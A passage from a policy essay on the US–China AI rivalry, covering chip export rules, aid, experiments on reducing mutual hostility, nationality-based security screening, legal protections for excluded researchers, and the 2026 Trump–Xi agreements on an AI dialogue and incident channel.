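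Nobody has fought a proxy war over AI, but the contest could make existing wars worse if the United States and China armed opposite sides with autonomous weapons, partly to test them. For now, people in most other countries have more reason to worry about whether they will get access to AI.

### Who gets the chips?

In its last full week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy the chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries could not buy them. Every other country, including India, Poland and Kenya, faced limits on the total it could import. The United States and those 18 allies and partners together had about an eighth of the world's people.

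The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most powerful AI systems in places Washington trusted. A Kenyan university would probably not have noticed it, because orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count toward a country's limit. It mainly affected people who wanted to build large data centres. But countries with no part in the contest also learned that their access to an important technology depended on how useful or risky they seemed to Washington. Polish officials complained that their country, a loyal NATO ally, did not deserve to be in the second tier.

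The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it would have taken effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Officials also feared that these countries would buy from China instead, so competition with China, the original reason for restricting their access, became a reason for restoring it four months later.

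Both powers then began to court these countries openly. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, with help from government lenders. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, warned against letting a few countries and companies keep AI to themselves, and proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. Chinese companies were already releasing capable models that anyone could download for free. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, American officials announced a Tech Corps that would send volunteers to help partner countries use American AI. The Tech Corps is part of the Peace Corps, which John F. Kennedy founded in 1961 partly to compete with the Soviet technicians and teachers working abroad.

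Leaders of poorer countries have mostly asked for the means to build AI themselves. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the global South lacked computing power, talent, data and money. Two months later, African governments meeting in Kigali called for computing power and data under African control, and for a $60 billion fund to pay for them. They have reason to doubt that the race will close the gap by itself, and Pew found that 51% of respondents expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. These are mostly governments' requests, though, and a government that wants a national data centre may have different priorities from a farmer who wants a reliable weather forecast in her own language.

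So far, the AI contest has not increased aid as the Cold War did. The Trump administration cancelled most programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency, and closed it on 1 July 2025, about three weeks before the order to promote AI exports. Many supporters of foreign aid had argued that cutting it would help China, but this did not prevent the cuts. The closure is a strong reason to doubt that competition with China will protect poor countries, though it had domestic causes and so doesn't show that framing AI as a race reduced concern for them.

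### Does the motive matter to the people helped?

A government may help a population to court them for its own advantage, or because it cares about them and would help anyway. The difference may not matter to someone who needs help now. A Chinese immigrant who became an American citizen in 1944 could vote, whatever Roosevelt's reasons for signing the law that allowed Chinese immigrants to naturalize. A clinic in Nairobi that used a free Chinese model to diagnose tuberculosis would cure the same number of patients whether the model's developers wanted to save lives or gain market share.

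The motive matters more over time, because a government that helps only for advantage can stop when the advantage is gone. Aid fell when the Soviet threat did, although the recipients were no less poor. Motive also affects how much help people get. A government that wants to impress foreigners can be satisfied with a famous court ruling, even if Black children in Arkansas are still kept out of white schools. People can more easily keep what a government gives to win them over when it is a legal right, such as citizenship for Chinese immigrants, than when it is a yearly grant or a licence to buy chips.

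Rival powers usually court people in third countries rather than each other's citizens, but American refugee policy during the Cold War was an important exception. For decades, US law favoured people fleeing communist countries. The United States took in about 38,000 Hungarians after Soviet troops crushed their revolt in 1956, and later hundreds of thousands of Cubans, partly because each arrival embarrassed Moscow or Havana. Americans who see the AI contest as a struggle against autocracy could make the same case for welcoming Chinese dissidents and engineers. The government has moved in the other direction, limiting refugees from all countries to 7,500 for the 2026 fiscal year, the lowest limit on record.

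## Which messages and contacts reduce hostility between rival peoples?

Rival governments have few strategic reasons to be kind to each other's citizens, so some researchers have looked for ways to reduce hostility directly. The simplest is to change a word or two. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) describes an experiment in which Americans read an invented news article about the theft of intellectual property. Some read that "China" was responsible, and others that the "Chinese government" was. Of those who read about the government, 28% had a very favourable opinion of legal immigrants from China, compared with 14% of those who read about "China". They were also more likely to think that people of Chinese descent were much more loyal to the United States than to China (21% compared with 11%).

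Bick reported in the Northwest Asian Weekly that Collitt had expected this because "China" can seem to include the Chinese people. The survey was a project of the Committee of 100, which campaigns for Chinese Americans and has an interest in the result, but the research organization NORC interviewed the 2,021 adults in May and June 2025, according to the Committee's *State of Chinese Americans 2025 Survey Methodology* (2025). NORC deliberately included many people from small ethnic groups, then weighted the answers to match the population. This made the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 560 people. If half the respondents read each version, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

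A modest effect is more likely. If everyone's opinion had shifted by the same amount, a rise from 14% to 28% would mean a shift of about half a standard deviation. Whole news stories about a Chinese threat moved opinion by only about 0.2 standard deviations, and it would be odd if one added word did more. Collitt and colleagues published only the share who gave the most positive answer. That share includes people who went from liking Chinese immigrants to liking them very much, but not people who only stopped disliking them, so the wording may have made friendly people friendlier without reducing hostility.

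No participant read a version that left out the culprit, so it is also unclear whether naming the "Chinese government" reduced hostility or naming "China" increased it. The published results don't cover people living in China, any change in behaviour, or whether the effect lasted.

Precise wording can stop blame from spreading by accident, but it can't do much when the speaker is accusing immigrants of helping Beijing. In Tan and Tao's experiment, the message that lowered trust in Chinese Australians did name the Chinese government, but it described that government as working through the local Chinese community. Still, precise wording takes almost no effort, and a senator who adopts it can go on supporting export controls.

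### A partner who likes chocolate ice cream

Li and Shi's *Humanizing the Other* describes the only one of these experiments that tested both peoples, a survey run in the United States and China at the same time. Li and Shi asked a control group how favourably they felt toward the other country. They told everyone else that they had a partner there taking the same survey. Some learned nothing about the partner, and others got a few personal details. In the American questionnaire, China Data Lab's *Parallel Survey 2020 Wave 1*, the partner was 28, lived in Chongqing and liked chocolate ice cream.

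About 65% of the Chinese control group viewed the United States unfavourably, and 59% of the American control group viewed China unfavourably. Having a partner raised favourability by 12.2 percentage points among Americans and 7.9 among Chinese participants, according to Georgetown University's *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment in the United States and China* (2021). A draft by Li and Shi, *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, gives averages on a six-point scale. In what appears to be the Chinese sample, these were 2.99 in the control group, 3.23 with an unknown partner and 3.43 with a partner whose personal details were provided.

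Some of this was probably politeness. These participants had read that their partner could see their answer before giving their own, and most people are more polite about a country when someone from that country is listening. But politeness can't explain all of it. Two other groups read that their partner had already finished the survey and had rated the participant's country either "very favorable" or "very unfavorable". The average in the same sample rose to 3.63 after the friendly rating and fell to 2.61 after the hostile one.

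The drop makes it harder to turn this experiment into a policy. Most people in both control groups disliked the other country, so a real partner chosen at random would more often have been unfriendly than friendly. Few would have chosen "very unfavorable", and a milder answer might have done less damage. Still, a humanizing message may work best if it sticks to everyday details like the ice cream and omits politics.

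Li and Shi asked for the rating immediately after introducing the partner, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Later in the questionnaire, they asked Americans how warmly they felt toward people living in China and whether American universities should admit fewer Chinese students. Those answers would be better evidence of moral concern than opinions of "China", but the published summaries don't include them.

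### Correcting what each side thinks the other believes

People who think another group sees them as less than human often dehumanize that group in return, and they may be wrong about what the other group thinks. *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions* (Landry, Schooler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether correcting this mistake reduces dehumanization. The study was of Democrats and Republicans, not Americans and Chinese people. An earlier survey had found that supporters of each party greatly overestimated how much the other side dehumanized them.

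In the largest of three experiments, the researchers recruited 2,513 party supporters and randomly divided them into two groups. One group read an explanation of dehumanization and of the Ascent of Man scale, then learned that people in each party expect the other party to dehumanize them more than it does. The control group read nothing. Everyone then rated both parties on the scale and said how well words such as "savage" described the other side. They also said how they would feel about having a doctor from the other party, and whether their own party should hurt the other even at the country's expense. About six days later, 2,127 of them answered the same questions again.

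The correction reduced dehumanization by 0.56 standard deviations immediately, and the effect was still 0.32 six days later. Across the three experiments, the immediate change on the Ascent of Man scale averaged 16 points out of 100. Effects on other attitudes were much smaller. The effect on the wish to avoid people from the other party was a reduction of 0.16 standard deviations at first and 0.10 at the second survey, when the small drop in willingness to hurt the other party was no longer detectable. The correction worked less well on Republicans. Landry and colleagues did not measure behaviour. Also, the control group read nothing, so just bringing up dehumanization may have made some people who read the correction more careful about their answers.

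The method would probably not work as well between Americans and Chinese people. Landry and colleagues point out that a similar message about Muslims reduced Americans' dehumanization in one experiment but failed in four of five later studies. One possible reason is that participants in the later studies did not dehumanize Muslims much to begin with. Americans in Kteily's sample rated Chinese people only three points below Americans, which leaves little room for a 16-point improvement. The method would make more sense for the minority who give very low ratings, or during a crisis that had pushed ratings down.

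The correction also has to be true. If Americans guessed correctly how people in China see them, a researcher would have nothing reassuring to tell them. In a questionnaire, Li and Shi asked Americans to guess what share of people in China felt favourably toward the United States. Asking both populations a similar question about dehumanization would show whether there is a mistake to correct.

### Meeting people from the other side

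The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice best when people meet as equals, work together toward a common goal and have the support of the authorities. Hundreds of studies have since found that people who have more contact with another group are less prejudiced against it. But tolerant people are more likely to seek out foreigners. To isolate the effect of contact, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and two colleagues looked for experiments that had assigned it at random and measured the results at least a day later. By 2019 they had found only 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.4 standard deviations, though the effect was weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. None of the experiments tested interracial contact among adults over 25.

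One of the best later experiments measured behaviour. The political scientist Salma Mousa organized football leagues for Iraqi Christians displaced by the Islamic State group, and randomly gave some of the teams Muslim players. Six months after the season, Christians who had played with Muslims were still more likely to train with them than Christians from all-Christian teams were. But they were not much more likely to eat at a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul, and their general attitudes toward Muslims did not consistently improve. This suggests that contact can create lasting goodwill toward the people someone has met without extending it to the whole group.

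Studies of students abroad must also account for who chooses to go. Calvert Jones compared American students who had just returned from studying abroad with others who were about to leave, so both groups had chosen to travel. The returning students saw other countries as less threatening but didn't feel a stronger sense of community with foreigners.

Yingjie Fan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues found that Chinese first-year students at American universities already favoured liberal democracy more than students in China did. Reading racist comments about Chinese people made these first-year students more supportive of authoritarian rule, while reading non-racist criticism of the Chinese government did not. Exchange can therefore backfire if the hosts are hostile. The result also supports the case for precise wording, here with evidence from the people who hear the criticism.

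*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that they also write AI safety papers together. Some contact has continued through very bad periods in relations. An AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has met twelve times since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. But it involves only about 40 experts, who presumably wanted to talk in the first place. The anger at Anthropic among Chinese technologists who know Americans also shows that contact does not prevent hostility over policy.

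Much larger numbers of ordinary people met online in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok and many American users moved to the Chinese app RedNote (Xiaohongshu). *Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion-Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (2025) found that Chinese users were often curious and open at first but later became more selective about whom they welcomed. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) found that the newcomers mostly kept to content from their own culture, which often drew them back to their old platforms. The episode shows that many Americans and Chinese people were happy to talk to each other during the AI contest, but not that talking changed them, because people who feared or disliked the Chinese had little reason to download the app.

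### A common danger or a common task?

Sherif first tried to end the hostility between the Eagles and the Rattlers, two rival groups of boys, by bringing them together for meals and films, but they threw food at each other. His staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start, which both groups pulled with a rope. Before these tasks, the boys chose fewer than a tenth of their friends from the other group. Afterwards, the Rattlers chose more than a third and the Eagles almost a quarter. On the way home, the Rattlers spent the last of their prize money on drinks for both groups.

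That is a large change in behaviour, but it took several tasks over several days and involved only 22 boys. Sherif also didn't follow up to see whether they stayed friends.

Some writers hope that uncontrolled AI could have the same effect as the blocked water supply. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that the two countries should treat AI catastrophe as a shared danger, as rivals have done with nuclear weapons. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) proposes joint risk assessments and more academic collaboration. Their case for cooperation on safety may be right even if cooperation doesn't improve public feeling. The evidence conflicts on whether a shared fear of AI would also make Americans and Chinese people care more about each other.

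The hopeful evidence comes from *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020), which proposed that differences between people look smaller next to a machine. In one of its six studies, 323 Americans read either that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were a fad. The first group was slightly less prejudiced against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In another study, people rated members of these groups as possible doctors, politicians or in-laws, and gave them nearly eight points more out of 100 if the list also included a robot. That result might be weak evidence about prejudice, however, because almost anyone may seem better suited to these roles when compared with a robot.

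Jackson and colleagues also asked 729 people to divide imaginary bonuses, averaging $100 each, among workers in a future community. Participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers when all the workers were human, and only $1.29 less when some were robots. But in the next study, writing about the growing robot workforce had no overall effect on prejudice. None of these participants was thinking about a rival country, and the researchers did not test whether the effects lasted.

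More recent research suggests the opposite. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) found that people who felt threatened by robots became less willing to help others, apparently because they were anxious about the future of humanity or their society. In an experiment with 400 people, the threat reduced participants' willingness to help outsiders but not members of their own group. In another, with 161 people, it also reduced actual helping, measured by letters of encouragement to people who needed help.

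Both groups of researchers could be right. Someone may come to see foreigners as fellow humans and still be too worried to help them. If so, a frightening warning about AI might narrow people's concern for foreigners, as the experiments on fear and empathy suggest, while a reminder of what humans have in common might widen it. But adding such a reminder to a frightening message may not be enough. In GovAI's 2018 experiment, the version of the arms race warning that included Stephen Hawking's appeal to the good of all people had no clear effect.

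A danger can also unite some people against others. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) reminded some Americans of common enemies, Iran and Russia, before an online task in which they could learn from a member of the other party. The reminder made Republicans less willing to learn from Democrats and did not noticeably change Democrats' behaviour. This fits Brewer's warning that groups that don't trust each other may blame each other when they face a shared threat.

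The AI danger is especially easy to blame on the other side. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot experiment with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half first read a scenario in which China was about to hand its military to a rapidly improving AI, and said whether they would order an American attack. Their estimates of the chance of various forms of US–China cooperation over the next century were then five to nine percentage points higher. But 38% of them, about eight people, had said they would order the attack. The scenario may have made both cooperation and war seem more likely, but the sample is far too small to settle anything, and predicting cooperation is different from supporting it.

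Both sides also have to see a common danger as dangerous. In Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities, AI that escapes human control came last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The two publics also show little enthusiasm for common rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found a general preference for international AI regulation across seven countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

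A shared task looks like a more promising way to reduce hostility than a shared fear. When Cikara and colleagues had two invented teams earn a bonus together, the gap in sympathy between teammates and members of the other team almost vanished, without any appeal to fear. American and Chinese researchers could, for example, build an AI system together to detect disease outbreaks, and each country could see what it had gained. Trust would be the main difficulty, because both countries have secrets to protect, unlike the boys who pulled on a rope together in Sherif's experiment.

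### Small messages and hostile leaders

One objection to all of these remedies is that a kind message can't compete with years of hostile speeches. Landry and colleagues' correction reduced dehumanization, but the effect shrank by more than 40% in six days. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about 0.04 standard deviations after a month, though such effects may fade more slowly after the first week. A president can speak about China every day, and *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* found that hostile messages have effects of their own.

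Hostile policies can also undo the goodwill that messages and contacts build. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports experiments in which American trade barriers reduced Chinese people's support for trade and for cooperation on technology, partly because they wanted to retaliate against the United States. Chinese students who have just made American friends may still want their government to retaliate against new US chip controls.

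The objection is strong against a single article or survey message, but leaders don't fully control public opinion. Americans warmed to China between 2023 and 2026 while politicians of both parties were talking about an AI race. In the Committee of 100's survey, only 23% supported broadly banning Chinese students and researchers from entering the US to do research, and 59% wanted the US to work more closely with China on issues that affect both countries.

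The remedies may have another weakness. The experiments tested members of the public, but officials imposed most of the recent exclusions, and they did so while public opinion was improving. Making voters a little friendlier may not change a secretary of state's decisions about visas.

If an official or newspaper always writes "the Chinese government" instead of "China" when referring to the government, readers see the distinction every day, so the approach doesn't depend on one message having a lasting effect. Editors can adopt this wording even if the president does not. Researchers could test it by sending people a daily news summary for several months, with "China" in one version and "the Chinese government" in the other, and then asking them to donate to earthquake victims in Sichuan.

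## Which laws and agreements could limit exclusion during an AI contest?

A law can restrain even an official who lacks the goodwill that careful wording depends on. Any such law has to allow for real Chinese espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI technology. By May a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government may have good reason to guard AI secrets strictly. It can punish specific acts, limit access to secrets, or exclude a whole nationality, but a nationality ban affects far more innocent people than the other two.

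### Guarding secrets or sorting people

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting technology from American universities, and some wanted to restrict what foreign scientists could see and hear. In 1985 Ronald Reagan instead issued National Security Decision Directive 189, under which the government was to classify research that was too dangerous to share and leave other basic research open as far as possible. Security clearances normally go only to American citizens, but secret work was a small part of American science, and foreign physicists could carry on with the rest.

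This policy is harder to apply to AI because private companies hold the most valuable secrets, and few of those are classified. A company can still apply the same principle by letting very few employees copy a model's weights, requiring two people to approve each transfer, and limiting how much data can leave its computers. These precautions work against a thief from any country, and spies often aren't citizens of the country they spy for. A ban on Soviet citizens would not have stopped any of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb. Three were Americans born in New York, and the fourth was a German-born British physicist.

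China does recruit heavily among people of Chinese origin, so nationality tells an investigator something. But it says very little about any one person.

### 20 agents among 10,000 researchers

If 10,000 researchers from a rival country worked in American laboratories and 20 of them were agents, a ban on that nationality would stop all 20. It would also exclude 9,980 innocent people and miss every agent with a different passport, including any the rival recruited to get around the ban.

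Checking people individually also produces errors. Suppose 20 of 10,000 researchers are agents, and a check catches 80% of agents but wrongly fails 5% of innocent people. It would catch 16 agents and fail 499 innocent researchers. Only about 3% of the people who fail would be agents, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely or to move someone away from secrets, but is not nearly enough to justify an arrest.

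Real checks may do worse than this. In 2003 the US National Academy of Sciences examined lie detector tests of the kind the Energy Department was using on laboratory staff. In its hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, while a test that failed only about 40 innocent people would miss eight spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

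People who favour a ban can reply that one missed agent may be enough to steal a model that cost billions of dollars. In the invented example, the ban stops four more agents than the check and excludes 9,481 more innocent people, or about 2,370 for each extra agent stopped. At an invented $100,000 of lost work per excluded researcher, the ban is worth it if each of those agents would do more than $237 million of damage, and the theft of a leading AI model could easily do more.

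This reply justifies much less than a general ban, because it holds only if all 10,000 researchers can reach something worth stealing. If only 300 work near such secrets, the government could move those 300 to other projects and leave the other 9,700 alone. An agent among the 9,700 might still try to hack or befriend his way in, but so might an agent with an American passport. The $100,000 figure also omits what a rival gains when an excluded researcher takes her skills home, as Qian Xuesen did. So the arithmetic can support a nationality rule for nuclear weapons sites or for the few rooms where people handle model weights, but it gives little support to a ban on all Chinese students.

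Individual checks protect people only if investigators don't use ancestry as a shortcut. In the 1990s the FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American at Los Alamos, of giving China the design of a warhead. Prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling secret files but never charged him with spying. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him. The laboratory's former head of counterintelligence said investigators had singled Lee out largely because of his ethnicity, but officials denied this.

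In a fairer check, the agency would tell the researcher why she failed, let her respond, and allow an appeal to someone outside the agency. Some of the evidence may have to stay secret. In such cases, Britain and Canada let a security-cleared lawyer see it on the person's behalf, although the lawyer usually can't discuss it with them.

### What courts will stop

The Supreme Court did not disown its Korematsu decision until 2018, when it called the decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided" in *Trump v. Hawaii*. In the same case, the Court voted five to four to uphold a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The government had given a security reason for the ban, and the majority required little more. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that her colleagues were repeating Korematsu's logic.

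American courts give the president wide power over foreigners who are still abroad. A Chinese student refused a visa at the consulate in Shanghai has almost no legal protection, while a Chinese researcher already in Boston can usually get a hearing. American citizens have the most protection. A 1971 law, passed partly because of the World War II camps for Japanese Americans, forbids the federal government to detain a citizen unless an act of Congress allows it.

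The right to a hearing can come too late for some people. In April 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that people facing deportation under the Alien Enemies Act must get notice and a chance to challenge their removal. By then, the government had already used the act to fly more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador.

Courts have also been slow to strike down limits on land ownership. From 1913 California barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, and the state's highest court did not strike the law down until 1952. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the Texas land law, and that November an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to block a similar law in Florida. Both courts reasoned that the bans did not apply to the Chinese citizens who had sued, because they had made their homes in the United States, so they could buy houses there. Neither ruling settled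 whether a state may bar someone whose home is still in China from buying property.

International law has a similar gap. In Qatar v. United Arab Emirates (2021), the International Court of Justice ruled that the main treaty against racial discrimination does not cover discrimination based on current nationality. Chinese researchers whose own government stops them from going abroad have even less legal recourse, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party and rarely challenge it on national security.

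### Paying for mistakes

The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 gave $20,000 and an apology to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had removed or detained. The government paid a total of $1.6 billion to about 82,000 people. Most of the others who had been removed or detained had died. A 1948 law had offered compensation for lost property, but the government paid only about $37 million under it, partly because many families had lost the papers they needed to prove a claim.

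Whether scientists get redress has depended on whether they could keep pursuing their cases. Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American who forecast floods for the National Weather Service, was arrested in 2014 on suspicion of passing information about dams to China.

Prosecutors dropped the charges five months later, and in 2022 the Commerce Department agreed to pay her about $1.8 million. Congress has not created a general compensation program for scientists whose cases collapsed under the China Initiative. If an agency had to compensate everyone it wrongly accused, it would have a reason to check its evidence before an arrest.

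The Justice Department's review ended the China Initiative much faster than a lawsuit could have, but an official's decision is easy to reverse. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive a version of the programme, though the Senate did not follow. By 2026 lawyers were complaining of a second China Initiative.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Legal safeguards are under less pressure if the two governments treat each other less as an urgent threat. Desecuritization means handling most disputes about AI through ordinary politics, as they handle disputes about soybeans, and it doesn't require them to become friends.

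Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to hold a regular AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text says "AI" throughout, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

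Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident under the agreement. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

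Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the APEC summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which reproduces the account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. Chinese summaries leave out a lot, so the omission doesn't amount to a denial, but Bessent's remark is weak evidence of a firm commitment. Neither side has explained how the understanding would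 work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The hostile language continued alongside the talks. About two weeks before the September summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. After the meeting, Bessent, who also in effect described AI accidents as a shared risk, said American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

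The talks survived a spying scandal. According to Liu and Widder, Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia a week before the Shenzhen meeting, amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese agent. China called the spying accusations groundless, and Bessent said that the two presidents did not discuss them. If tensions had been higher, the case might have led to demands to purge Chinese employees.

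Analysts disagree about how long the calm will last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that some see the new chip curbs as a test of a fragile détente. After an earlier summit in May, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and talks would only manage it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that working-level and military contacts could make stability more durable than a friendship between two leaders could (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

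These agreements cover machines, soldiers and trade, which is their most important limitation for foreigners affected by the contest. None of the eight points on the Chinese list concerns student visas or scientists' right to travel.

### Hotlines, treaties and Pugwash

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the AI incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Such a link is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

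The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 may be a better model. It required American and Soviet captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints, even through the worst years of the early 1980s. They could do so because the agreement defined bad behaviour, which the AI channel does not yet do.

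Limits on AI itself would be harder to check than limits on weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often badly wrong. They also suggest that very capable AI could help monitor agreements. The Soviet Union broke even a treaty with a clear rule, the ban on biological weapons. It joined in the 1970s and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had destroyed its own stocks and did not learn the full scale of the Soviet programme until defectors described it around the end of the Cold War.

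That case is the best evidence for the objection that calm relations can hide a real threat. It would be a mistake for a government to relax security at AI laboratories after a friendly summit. But it can keep its security and counterintelligence while dropping suspicion of people who have no access to secrets. Harassing Soviet immigrants in Brooklyn, for example, would not have uncovered the biological weapons.

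Scientists sometimes talked when governments could not. Twenty-two of them met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Three came from the Soviet Union and one, Zhou Peiyuan, came from China, whose government the United States did not recognize. At later Pugwash conferences, scientists who advised both superpowers discussed how to detect nuclear tests, before the 1963 treaty banned all but underground ones. The meetings' contribution is hard to measure because many participants were making the same arguments inside their own governments. They took some risk by attending, since a US Senate subcommittee suspected the conferences of serving Soviet propaganda. Bernie Sanders faced much the same charge in 2026 for his panel with two Chinese scientists.

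### Protecting people while the rivalry lasts

The Cold War also produced agreements to exchange students. Under a 1958 agreement, Americans and Soviets began to study in each other's countries, even though the FBI assumed, correctly, that some of the Soviets were spies. One of the first to attend Columbia University was Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer. Another was Alexander Yakovlev, who later helped Mikhail Gorbachev open up the Soviet system. A ban on Soviet students would have kept out both men, although Yakovlev might have become a reformer anyway.

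An international promise about how to treat people can be useful even when one side breaks it. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states promised to make it easier for relatives to visit each other, for couples to marry across borders and for journalists to get visas. The Soviet government often broke these promises. Dissidents in Moscow then quoted the promises to the government, and Western governments raised individual cases by name.

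Some protections would hold even if relations collapsed, though the incident channel and the prosecutors' current policy are much easier to abandon. The law against detaining citizens applies under any president, and a company's limits on copying model weights don't depend on politics in Washington. If war came, the Fourth Geneva Convention would apply to Chinese citizens in the United States and American citizens in China. It allows a government to intern enemy civilians only when its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and requires a court or board to review each case at least twice a year.

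Congress could give each new restriction an expiry date, making it less likely to remain in force after the reason for it has passed. The government kept its post-2001 registration rules on the books until 2016, five years after it had stopped using them. Agencies could also publish how many people they exclude and how many spies they catch under each rule. Few such figures exist for the measures of 2025 and 2026.

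Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could promise to let AI researchers attend scientific meetings in either country without one government taking their passports or the other cancelling their visas. Neither side would have to reveal any secrets to keep this promise.
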